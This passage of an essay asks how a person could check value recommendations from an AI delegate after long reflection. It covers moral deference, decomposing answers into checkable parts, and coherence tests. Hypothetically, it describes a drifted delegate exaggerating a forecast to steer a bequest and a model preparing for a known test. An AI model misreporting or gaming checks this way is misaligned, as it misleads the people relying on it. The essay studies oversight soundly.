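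A delegate could behave like this without drifting. In the year 1,000 it recommends gardens, in the year 1,200 it recommends forests again, and in the year 5,000 it returns to gardens for a subtler reason. Even if its answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, the birdwatcher does not know whether she has stopped it too early.

### Other people and moral experts

The birdwatcher can ask other people what they think of the gardens, and some of them will be wise. Most other birdwatchers will probably share her horror, while an animal welfare group might side with the delegate. She has to decide whose judgement to trust, and she may choose the people who already agree with her.

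Yet people rely on experts all the time for things they cannot check. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, asks why morality seems different. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, illustrate the puzzle with two conversations. Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is, and believes her when she says Estonia. John asks a moral expert whether eating meat is permissible. She says it is, and he believes it only because she said so. Luc's behaviour is normal, but many people find John's suspicious. If there were moral facts, some people should know them better than others, and relying on those people should be as ordinary as asking for directions.

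The puzzle concerns *pure* moral deference, where the adviser's only advantage is a supposed moral one. If John asks a friend which charity saves the most lives per dollar, he relies on her knowledge of charities. If he is annoyed with a disruptive student and asks a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves, he relies on her being less biased. Philosophers call such deference *impure*, and it bothers nobody. In a case of pure deference, John slaps a man at a colloquium for misreading his question, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible here. Stephanie knew no more about the situation than John did and was thinking no more clearly.

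Davia and Palmira argue that this case looks suspicious because John and Stephanie are *epistemic peers*. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Some philosophers think a person should stand firm when a peer disagrees, and others think both should move towards the middle or suspend judgement. None of these positions requires adopting the peer's opinion wholesale. John mistakenly treats an equal as an authority, and people can recognise this mistake while still believing that there are moral facts.

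A delegate that has worked through a thousand years of arguments is hardly the birdwatcher's peer. Deferring to it looks more like asking the unbiased colleague for a grade, so the explanation based on peerhood gives her no reason to be suspicious. But Kelly's definition of a peer includes freedom from bias, and a delegate that drifted may have become more biased as it learned more arguments. She would need to know whether it has drifted before deciding whether to treat it as her superior.

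McGrath favours another explanation. People want to understand why an action is right as well as to do it, and someone who merely defers misses that understanding. Davia and Palmira reply with the case of a person who knows that a neurosurgeon will erase all memory of her decision afterwards. She will have no lasting understanding whether she defers or thinks for herself, yet deferring still seems suspicious to them. If McGrath is right, the birdwatcher who plants gardens on the delegate's word would miss out on understanding why that is right, even if the advice was perfect.

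She might still hope to recognise a good moral adviser. Cholbi argues that moral experts need moral theory, partly because other people can judge an expert only by the reasons behind the advice. An adviser who rejected all general principles might have excellent judgement about each case but could hardly show a stranger why the advice was right. Cholbi lists warning signs that a non-expert can spot: the adviser gives inconsistent advice, cannot explain why similar cases differ, or has no answer to elementary objections.

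The warning signs would expose a muddled delegate, but rarely one that had drifted and had spent centuries refining its theory. Cholbi accepts that supporters of rival moral theories can be equally consistent and equally good at answering objections, so these strengths do not show which theory is true.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, writing that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Most readers of the philosopher Derek Parfit can see that his work is very good, though few could have written it. If this holds at every level, philosophers could assess AI systems somewhat better at philosophy than they are, and those systems could assess the next ones. But a thousand years is a large gap, and a podcast from Forethought discusses the difficulty that people may be unable to judge philosophy far beyond their own level.

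In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai used pictures of hands to explain the same difficulty. Image generators at the time often drew hands with six fingers, and anyone could see the mistake. Nobody has such a quick test for bad philosophy. A commenter objected that this was only one case of a general problem, since an economic policy can also look good but be bad. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. They may be unable to restore a forest, let alone the goal of an AI that has taken over the planning.

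### No fact, or no access

The argument doesn't establish why the standard is missing. There may be no fact about whether the gardens are better than the forests, or there may be one, but the birdwatcher has no independent way to learn it. A commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* found it plausible that there is no correct way to do philosophy, "similar to how there are no 'right preferences'". Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it.

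If there is a fact about what forests are worth, it makes sense for the birdwatcher to delay and look for better evidence. If there is none, evidence can't tell her which answer is true, and she will eventually have to choose. Even then, she can object to drift. For example, she can object if a delegate stopped loving forests because it was lonely, since none of her standards supports that change.

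Moral realists believe there is a moral fact that does not depend on what the birdwatcher or her delegate feels. Some realists think moral facts are ultimately facts of another kind, such as facts about welfare. Observation might then settle the question, but only for someone who already knew which facts to look at, and philosophers disagree about that. Other realists think moral facts are irreducible, so two people could know all the same facts about hawks and finches and still differ in their moral evidence. If people have some faculty for detecting moral facts, the delegate's might have improved or deteriorated over a thousand years, and the delegate's answer would not show which.

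Realism also has the odd consequence that apparent drift can count as growth. Suppose loneliness pushes the delegate into a moral belief that happens to be true. If the birdwatcher wants above all to believe the truth about morality, the change is an improvement by one of her standards, despite its cause.

### When ideal deliberation makes the answer right

According to *idealising subjectivism*, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts and resolving inconsistencies. In 2021, Carlsmith described this view as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, and then explained why it troubled him.

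If the birdwatcher's delegate carries out the right idealisation, whatever it concludes is right for her by definition. It then can't drift away from the right answer, so the view seems well suited to delegation. But the delegate might carry out a wrong idealisation. A blow to the head or brainwashing would also produce new values, so whether the delegate's conclusion is right for her depends on which process counts as ideal.

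Carlsmith imagined Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world of tiny mirror-like machines that compute something no human has a concept for. As far as he can explain, the machines are not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one where happy puppies play in the grass, and Galaxy Joe warns him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe, but he did not see how that showed whether he should trust the process.

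Carlsmith looked for ways to pick out the right idealisation. Requiring full information would at least remove mistakes about facts, but if facts alone never determine what to want, even someone who knows everything still has to decide which of two conflicting values should give way. The result could depend on the order in which that person read certain books. In what Carlsmith calls the *indeterminacy* problem, many equally good processes may lead to different values, with nothing to make one of them right.

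The person's own preferences may not settle which process of reflection to use, because people are as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about everything else, and their present preferences about reflection could be mistaken. Appealing instead to the preferences they would have after idealisation is circular, because they would first need to know which idealisation to use. Carlsmith compared this to choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Requiring the process to approve of itself does not help, because brainwashing can easily make people approve of brainwashing.

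Adding more checks did not solve the problem for him either. If ten copies thought for a thousand years and approved every step, he could still ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Carlsmith allowed that different processes might converge, or might agree enough to rule out the worst options. He concluded that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, and that deciding how far to follow them is partly an act of self-creation. If he is right, the birdwatcher may be looking for a fact that does not exist yet, because whether the delegate went wrong in the year 400 could depend partly on what she now decides to count as going wrong.

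*Constructivists* also deny that values exist independently of any point of view. They think a claim about values is true if it follows from the commitments of someone who has to decide what to do. As Davia and Palmira explain, some constructivists think that simply being an agent involves certain commitments. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts has to make herself into a unified agent, and that this commits her to Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the principle that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow.

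If Korsgaard is right, the birdwatcher comes closer to having a proof checker than on any other view. The delegate could send her a derivation that starts from commitments she cannot give up, and she could check it line by line, whoever wrote it. But philosophers dispute whether Korsgaard's derivation works, and even if it does, getting from the categorical imperative to a policy on hawks would take many more steps. David Velleman derives less from agency. He thinks agents necessarily aim to understand themselves, and that this aim leads them all to the same few, very general moral themes.

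On a more relativist version, the right answer for each person follows from that person's own commitments. The delegate could then be right about the gardens for itself but wrong for the birdwatcher, because its commitments have changed and hers have not. She could check the delegate's answer against her own commitments, but she is committed both to wild hawks and to preventing cruelty, so the result would depend on which commitment takes priority.

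### Would a better-prepared self know better?

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, gives an optimistic reply. Someone deciding whether to become a vegetarian usually first gathers information, compares similar cases, looks for her own biases and talks to people whose judgement she respects. Lohmar argues that she is then more likely to answer correctly than when she began. People expect this improvement before they start, or they would not bother. Afterwards they can often point to specific mistakes in their first reaction, and an outside observer would find the improvement plausible too.

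Lohmar then extends the argument to moral philosophers, who have much more time than most people, know the literature and face objections from colleagues. He grants that philosophers have biases, but doubts that these are strong enough to cancel the benefits, partly because of those objections. His argument also assumes that ordinary people do somewhat better than chance on moral questions, because someone who was merely less wrong than everybody else would be a poor expert.

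His case is convincing for preparation that lasts days or years, and it gives people a good reason to think before they act. But he shows at most that prepared selves do better on the whole. Suppose the birdwatcher would answer 60% of hard moral questions correctly, a faithful delegate 90% and a drifted one 20%. If a share p of delegates drifts, their average accuracy is

0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p.

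Delegates do better than she does as long as p is below 3/7, or about 43%. p is probably tiny for a week of reflection, but nobody has any data on reflection that lasts a thousand years. Even from a reliable estimate of p, she would learn only how delegates do on average, and she would still have to decide about the one that wants to remove the forests.

The reasons Lohmar gives for trusting prepared selves also weaken over a thousand years. People expect preparation to help because they have seen it help over much shorter periods. The delegate can list the errors in the birdwatcher's first reaction, but it would produce such a list whether its values had improved or merely drifted. If it worked alone, it had no colleagues to challenge its conclusions. Lohmar chose future selves partly because people do not fear losing control to them, but the birdwatcher does fear losing control to the delegate,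 because its values may replace hers while she is still alive to object.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral facts are facts about our attitudes, they should be easier for an AI to find, because what people would care about in certain counterfactual settings "is verifiable". He also notes that nobody can verify whether moral facts are facts about attitudes, and that careful reasoning might only make someone's beliefs consistent without correcting bad starting points. He discusses a plan to identify the best reasoning methods by first testing them on checkable questions. He thinks it about 60% likely that humanity could, at least in principle, create an AI that gets important moral questions right. That estimate is about what is possible for AIs in general, so it is little help in judging a particular delegate.

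His point about counterfactuals works well for small changes. We can tell Fred where the diamond is and see whether he chooses box B. But to check what the birdwatcher would value after a thousand years of thought, we would have to predict or simulate those years. If her copy also recommended gardens in a second run in the same setting, that would confirm what a copy of her recommends under those conditions. She would still have to decide whether a thousand years under those conditions is a good way to find out what she should value.

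## Checking the factual and logical parts of a value answer

The birdwatcher couldn't check the delegate's whole recommendation, but she could have checked parts of it. For example, the delegate must have assumed that finches would thrive in a garden without hawks, which an ecologist can test. *Decomposition* means splitting an answer about values into parts so that the original can check each part with a suitable method. It requires the delegate's reasons as well as its conclusion. The original gets a verdict on every testable part and is left with the judgment of how to weigh one good against another.

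### A fortune for the future

Suppose a widow has £10 million and has always meant to leave it to a charity that saves lives in poor countries. She asks her delegate whether that is the best use of it. After several centuries of thought, the delegate advises her to leave nothing to people alive now. Her executors should invest the money for a hundred years and then spend it on saving the lives of people who are alive at that time. The delegate gives these reasons, with all sums in today's money:

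| What the delegate asserts | Kind of claim | How the widow can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The charity saves a life for £5,000 today | Empirical | Read the trials and the charity's accounts |
| Investments will earn 3% a year after inflation | Empirical | Compare with past returns |
| Saving a life will cost £20,000 in a hundred years, because people will be richer | Empirical | Ask other forecasters, and try the delegate's method on old data |
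| The fund has a 50% chance of lasting that long | Empirical | Look up what happened to old charitable trusts |
| So £10 million saves 2,000 people now, or gives an even chance of saving about 9,600 later | Inference | Redo the calculation |
| The widow agrees that it makes no difference where a person lives, so it should make no difference when | Application of an agreed principle | Compare with what she agreed to |
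| The even chance of saving 9,600 people later is better than saving 2,000 now | Weighing one good against another | No independent check |

The inference takes a minute to verify. At 3% a year for 100 years, £10 million grows to 10 × 1.03^100, or about £192 million, enough to save about 9,600 people at £20,000 each. Checking the empirical claims takes more work, but other people can do it. If the widow trusts the delegate on a few of them, that is only impure deference, which nobody objects to.

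Applying an agreed principle is sometimes a matter of logic. If the widow agreed that nationality makes no difference, then it makes no difference whether somebody is from Peru or Chad. Extending the principle from place to time is different, because she may never have thought about people who do not exist yet. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes much of philosophy as deciding how to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to pigs, yet people may still care that it is extended in their way, even if they could not say exactly what that way is. The step from "where" to "when" therefore belongs largely to the remainder.

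The remaining question is whether an even chance of saving about 9,600 people in a hundred years is better than saving 2,000 people now for certain. Answering it involves judging how much future people matter and how to treat risk.

### How soon and how independently an error shows

The difference between a bounded task and a value question is one of degree. It depends on how soon an error would show and on whether people could recognise it without trusting somebody's judgement. The widow cannot check even all the factual parts of an answer, because she will be dead long before anyone learns what it costs to save a life in a hundred years.

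Running a proof checker immediately reveals a mistake in a formal proof. Calculations in physics are almost as easy to check. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems with verifiable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The physicists had at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in their own solutions. They could establish this by rechecking the calculations, without judging whether they or the model was better at physics.

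A forecast has an equally clear standard, but people have to wait for the outcome. Carlsmith points out that they can instead grade forecasts made long ago or over shorter periods. The widow could apply the delegate's method to the data available in 1926 and see whether it predicts today's costs. That would be good evidence about the method, though one past century is a small sample.

Research plans are harder to check. A team that carries out a plan learns whether the experiment worked, but rarely whether another plan would have taught it more. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge such plans. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then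 discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised preference, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. The rest were near chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a score can easily be off by ten percentage points, and the researchers benefited from a discussion that the models did not have.

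These low scores might mean that the models have poor judgement about research, or that the researchers do, since the researchers' preferences are the only standard in the test. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the physicists, they could check the answer by recalculating, but no calculation can show whether a research proposal is worth four months of work.

In the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues found that 17% of such disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. Rereading can clear up a misunderstanding, and experiments may eventually show how well a technique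 works. But no experiment shows how much novelty is worth compared with importance, so judging a research plan also involves a question of value that checking facts can't settle.

Other tests suggest that AI systems do better on the parts of research that can be judged by outcomes. In *TasteVal* (2026), which scores research choices by how the experiments turn out, the best AI system beat the human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

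Waiting a year or two to see what researchers publish is only a limited check on an answer about what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that the same community published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers, more in their concrete approaches than in their general directions. But the papers only show what researchers decided to work on, and a whole community can pursue the wrong thing. *IdeaTaste* also had experts review proposals without knowing which came from an AI. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the agents had not simply spotted opportunities that the community missed, although the experts may share the community's taste.

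Often the only check on a conceptual argument is the opinion of other people who have thought about the subject. Carlsmith uses the term *conceptual research* for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of this kind of reasoning. The main one uses the collection in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of positions on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Experts rated, among other things, whether each critique's claims are correct, how central the point it attacks is, and how successfully it attacks that point. A reader can sometimes prove that a critique contradicts itself or misstates the facts, but how much it weakens the position is largely a matter of judgement.

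Some conceptual work still gets indirect feedback. One example is a safety case, which is an argument that a new AI system is safe to deploy. Nobody can test it on a dangerous system without running the risk, but people can check how well similar arguments held up for systems where less was at stake. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that even different alien species would arrive at similar ways of making safety cases, because some ways of reasoning predict better than others.

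A final goal is at the far end of the scale. In ethics, Carlsmith writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but not whether the settled opinion is right. If the widow's trustees save 9,600 people in a hundred years, that will show that the forecasts were good, but not whether she should have saved 2,000 people a century earlier.

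### Value choices inside a calculation

Bounded tasks can also contain value questions. Suppose the widow had asked the delegate only to calculate which plan does more good per pound. The delegate would multiply 9,600 by the 50% chance that the fund lasts, and report that investing saves 4,800 people on average, compared with 2,000 for giving now. The arithmetic is right, and the task looks no more value-laden than calculating drug doses.

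But the delegate chose to count lives when it could have counted years of life. Suppose the charity mostly saves small children, who gain about 60 years each, while the future fund would mostly treat old people, who gain about 10. Giving now would then add 120,000 years of life, and investing would add 48,000 on average. Giving now becomes the better plan, although nobody corrected a fact or an arithmetic error. Averaging was also a choice, because it treats an even chance of saving 9,600 people as equal in value to saving 4,800 for certain.

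The delegate may also have left something out. A child who survives today may become a nurse and save other people, and the calculation does not include those people. The widow could verify every number without noticing the omission, since each number is correct. She needs someone other than the delegate to list what the calculation should include, just as an original who wants a theorem proved should not let the delegate write the formal statement. She can also ask for the result under several ways of counting. The choice of method would matter little if investing came out better under all of them, but here it matters a great deal, so she has to make that choice herself or knowingly leave it to the delegate.

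### When the remainder decides the answer

Sometimes the facts are enough to reject the advice. Counting lives and averaging over risk, investing beats giving now if

p · (c₀ / c₁₀₀) · (1 + r)^100 > 1,

where p is the chance that the fund lasts, c₀ and c₁₀₀ are the costs of saving a life now and in a hundred years, and r is the yearly return. The size of the fortune cancels out. With the delegate's figures the left side is 0.5 × 0.25 × 19.2, or 2.4. If the return were 2% instead of 3%, it would be only about 0.9. Investing would then save fewer people on average, and the widow could reject the advice without deciding how much future people matter, unless she thinks they matter more than people today.

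She can also use the formula to decide which estimates to check most carefully. Investing comes out ahead for any p above about 21%, so the delegate's estimate of the fund's chances could be far too optimistic without changing the result. The return has to be above about 2.1%, which leaves much less room for error. A drifted delegate that badly wanted the money to reach the future might exaggerate the return, and an independent economist could catch this.

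Suppose the economist confirms the 3%. Some people care a little less about a life the further in the future it is. If the widow discounts lives at a rate of d a year, she has to divide the left side by (1 + d)^100. At half a percent a year the result is about 1.5 and she should invest, but at one percent it is about 0.9 and she should give now. The two plans are equally good at just under 0.9%. She can't use a trial, a market record or a proof checker to determine which rate is right.

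None of the factual checks detects drift in this rate. A faithful delegate might discount future lives at 1% a year, as the widow would on reflection, while a drifted one might have stopped discounting them after centuries of isolation, when it no longer felt close to anyone living. Both report the same costs, returns and risks, and both calculate correctly, but the faithful delegate tells her to give the money away now and the drifted one tells her to invest it. Decomposition catches drift that distorts the delegate's facts or logic, but it misses the drift she has most reason to fear, which changes only how the delegate weighs one good against another.

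She started with a vague question about the future and a recommendation she could not assess, but she now knows that the recommendation depends on whether she discounts lives by more or less than about 0.9% a year. Few people have a firm opinion about that number, but she can see that a small change in values would reverse the advice. She may decide that centuries of thought are a poor reason to give up her own view on such a close question.

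Carlsmith would prefer not to let so much depend on one answer. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and help civilisation take its next few steps well, and he does not think people should focus on building "sovereign" systems, which they would trust to reflect and change themselves without limit and then act on whatever values resulted. He notes that people get ethical questions wrong all the time, and that such mistakes threaten the whole future only if they lead permanently down the wrong path. The widow could ask the delegate only for its estimates and choose the discount rate herself. She could also let her trustees reconsider the plan every ten years, so that they can still give the money away if the plan starts to look like a mistake.

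This approach works less well where people cannot revise the decision later. Carlsmith mentions early decisions about settling space, which may be too complicated for people to assess and may have permanent results. Giving an AI system a final goal that nobody can change would be an extreme case. Checking facts and logic can rule out goals that are impossible or rest on a false belief, but a great many goals would remain, and choosing among them depends almost entirely on the part of the answer that such checks can't test.

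## Testing whether the value answers are coherent

The widow can't look up the right discount rate, but she can ask her delegate hundreds of questions about money, risk and future people and check whether the answers are consistent. If the delegate says on Monday that it prefers investing and on Tuesday that it prefers giving now, and it learned nothing in between, something is wrong. Passing this test is weaker evidence than it was with matrix products, because many different sets of answers about values could be consistent.

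### What the tests look for

One test is to look for cycles in the delegate's preferences. Suppose the delegate compares giving the money away now, in 50 years and in 100 years. It prefers 50 years to now because the fund would save more people, and 100 years to 50 for the same reason. But it prefers now to 100 years because people that far in the future seem too remote. These preferences form a cycle, even though each one sounds reasonable on its own.

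A cycle can lead to a sure loss. Say a lawyer charges £10,000 to change the will, and the delegate thinks each improvement is worth the fee. The delegate starts with a will that gives the money away now, pays to change it to 50 years, pays again to change it to 100 years, and pays a third time to change it back to now. The will is the same as at the start, but the estate has lost £30,000, enough to save six people at the charity's current price. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

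A delegate that saw the whole sequence coming could refuse the first change, so a cycle need not do any harm in practice. But no utility function can represent a cycle. It would need U(50 years) > U(now), U(100 years) > U(50 years) and U(now) > U(100 years), which would make U(now) greater than itself. An AI that acts on a utility function would therefore have to ignore at least one of the three answers. For the same reason, a delegate that hands over only a finished utility function passes this test automatically. The widow learns something from the test only if the delegate answers each comparison separately.

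The delegate should also give the same answer when she swaps the order of the options or describes them differently. A plan that saves 2,000 of 10,000 sick people lets 8,000 die, and the delegate should judge it the same either way. Language models often fail such tests. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of desecration, and asked which was worse. Reversing the order of the pairs changed the resulting ranking of moral principles, or the cycles in it, in 26 of 30 sets of choices. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less stable.

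When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, and these rankings were almost identical. But for three of these models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. A tester who looks only at averages may therefore find an order that the delegate never followed.

Another test checks that the delegate does not accept both a claim and its negation. A contradiction is easy to find if the delegate says outright that the widow may leave nothing to people alive now and also that she may not. Contradictions between long answers are harder to find. For *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to reason within one school of ethics at a time, and gave them three versions of each scenario. AI agents and human annotators translated the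 answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Between almost none and 78% of the pairs contradicted each other, depending on the school and the scenario.

The delegate's general principles should also match its verdicts on particular cases. If it says that a life counts the same no matter when it is lived, it should not discount future lives when it chooses between two hospitals. If it says that some feature makes a case worse, adding that feature should not make its verdict more favourable. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then varied their criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

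Most of these tests require somebody to decide which questions deserve the same answer. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. A tester who thinks only the description has changed will record a failure, but another may think that pushing the man is a worse act. The widow should not leave this decision to the delegate, since it can explain away almost any inconsistency by finding a difference between the cases.

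### What a failure proves

Fluri and colleagues make the general argument that if questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must be related in a corresponding way. If a model's answers are not, at least one is wrong, although the test cannot show which. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for forecasts, its two probabilities missed this total by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of the pairs. They knew that these forecasts contained errors years before the outcomes could be known.

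They then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, and the share fell to 2.9%. But the model did no better when they reworded questions, and it still often broke Bayes' rule. GPT-4 is an old model, but a delegate could have the same problem if it prepared for one test. The widow should therefore use several tests and keep some of them hidden from the delegate.

The argument works only if a right answer exists, as Fluri and colleagues state. If there is no fact about how much future people matter, a failure can't show that the delegate got it wrong. It still shows that the widow can't follow all of the delegate's advice at once.

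A failure doesn't show that the delegate is bad at its work either. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, plays far better than any human. But Fluri and colleagues found positions that it evaluated very differently after they rotated or mirrored the board, although this made no difference to the game. Such large disagreements were rare, but the program's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by as much as 69 percentage points.

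A failure isn't good evidence of drift either, because the widow would probably fail many of the tests herself. She could take them before the delegate starts work and compare her results with the delegate's. If they contradict themselves in the same places, the delegate may have inherited her confusion. New contradictions would show that something in its thinking has changed, but the change could be growth whose implications the delegate has not yet worked out.

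### Two opposed rankings that both pass

Even if the delegate passes every test, this settles little. For example, the faithful delegate discounts future lives at 1% a year, while the drifted one no longer discounts them. Both accept the following forecasts about the widow's £10 million.

| When the trustees spend the money | People saved on average | Value at a 1% discount | Value with no discount |
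|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,000 | 2,000 (best) | 2,000 (worst) |
| In 25 years | 2,500 | 1,949 | 2,500 |
| In 50 years | 3,100 | 1,885 | 3,100 |
| In 100 years | 4,800 | 1,775 (worst) | 4,800 (best) |

The delegates rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite orders. Neither ranking has a cycle, because each delegate ranks the outcomes by a single number. Both delegates can give the same answer however a question is worded, and can avoid accepting both a claim and its negation. Each also has a general principle that matches all its verdicts. The widow therefore cannot use these tests to find out which ranking is hers.

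Any coherent ranking remains coherent when reversed. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, reversing all three preferences creates no cycle. Similarly, replacing a utility function U with −U gives an equally consistent agent with the opposite preferences.

Four outcomes can be paired in six ways, so a delegate that always picks a favourite can answer in 2^6 = 64 ways. Of these, 24 contain no cycle. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, of which 3,628,800 contain no cycle. A delegate that answered at random would have about a one in ten million chance of passing. A pass is excellent evidence that the delegate isn't guessing, but any of the more than three million rankings that pass could be the widow's.

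She can use her own convictions to narrow down the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes. If she is certain that giving now is better than waiting 100 years, that rules out 12 of them, but this conviction didn't come from the tests.

A similar problem affected a method for finding out what a language model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed showing the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training adjusts the probe to make

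[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

as small as possible across all the questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if the probe is certain that one of the answers is false. Nobody has to tell the probe which answers are right. The method relies on the idea that few things in a model other than its knowledge would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe can set p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question containing the word "cat", and do the reverse for all the others. Both terms are then always zero, although the probe detects only whether the word "cat" appears.

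This also happened in practice. The method usually classified film reviews correctly as positive or negative. But when the researchers added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review, the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a simulated character's beliefs can be consistent too. The values of a drifted delegate can also be consistent.

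### When drift makes a delegate more coherent

The widow's delegate can become more coherent as it drifts. *Value systematization* (Richard Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as scientists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. But while scientists have to balance simplicity against the data, someone who simplifies their values has to balance it against keeping the values they already have, which Ngo calls *conservatism*.

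His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral concerns with the single aim of maximising welfare. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful.

Suppose the widow cares about saving lives, but also about a promise she made to the charity and about the nurse who looked after her husband. She has never decided what should happen when these conflict, so she gives different answers on different days. After two centuries, her delegate concludes that all three concerns were really about saving as many lives as possible. It has a clear answer to every question and passes tests that she would fail, but it would break the promise and leave the nurse nothing if that saved one more life. If she knew, she might feel that the delegate had thrown away most of what she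 cared about.

A commenter under Ngo's post questioned why anyone would make such a change. They argued that a person who values three things for their own sake can use a simpler value as a shortcut in planning, but has no reason to start caring about the shortcut instead. The commenter thought people do this because they forget which values were original, and called it value drift. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone who cares about honesty may not know what counts as lying, or what to do when honesty conflicts with another rule, and a simpler value can give an answer.

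The widow's delegate has drifted if the commenter is right, but on Ngo's view it may have grown, provided that the widow wants clear answers enough to give up the promise and the nurse. Ngo does not think systematization is always bad, and gives the example of people who extend their concern from those around them to a far wider circle. The delegate becomes more coherent either way, so the tests cannot show whether it has drifted or grown.

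An experiment with a small language model shows how consistency can improve without better judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a version of Google's Gemma 4 write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels. The model judged its own arguments, and training rewarded the winners. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. But when it read about a personal conflict, it sided with the narrator about as often as before. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables, the only one of these tasks with clear right answers, fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

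Four well-chosen examples reduced the order effect more than training did. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained model these examples to imitate, it changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases. But it also accepted the user's framing of a problem in 29% of requests for advice, up from about 5%. Since four examples can change a model's behavior this much, the widow should not be very impressed that her delegate has become consistent after centuries of practice.

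### Values that really conflict

So far, coherence has seemed necessary but not sufficient for a good answer. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz gives reasons to doubt that it is necessary. Truths about geography fit together because they describe one planet. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague must be east of Paris, and anyone who believes otherwise is mistaken. A detective can catch lying witnesses for the same reason, since their story will probably clash with some fact eventually.

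Value pluralists think that truths about values may not fit together like this. They believe there are several basic values, which often conflict and have no common unit for trading one against another. Honesty can require the widow to tell a dying friend something that kindness requires her to keep quiet. She has to judge which matters more here, but overruling one value does not make it false, and she may rightly regret what she did. Queloz therefore argues that a conflict between two beliefs about values need not be evidence of a mistake. Forcing the beliefs into one system could even make them less accurate.

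If pluralists are right, a delegate may fail a coherence test because it has understood the widow's values correctly. Suppose it says she ought to keep her promise to the charity, because she gave her word, and also ought to break it, because the money could save more people elsewhere. A tester who records these answers without the reasons will count them as a contradiction.

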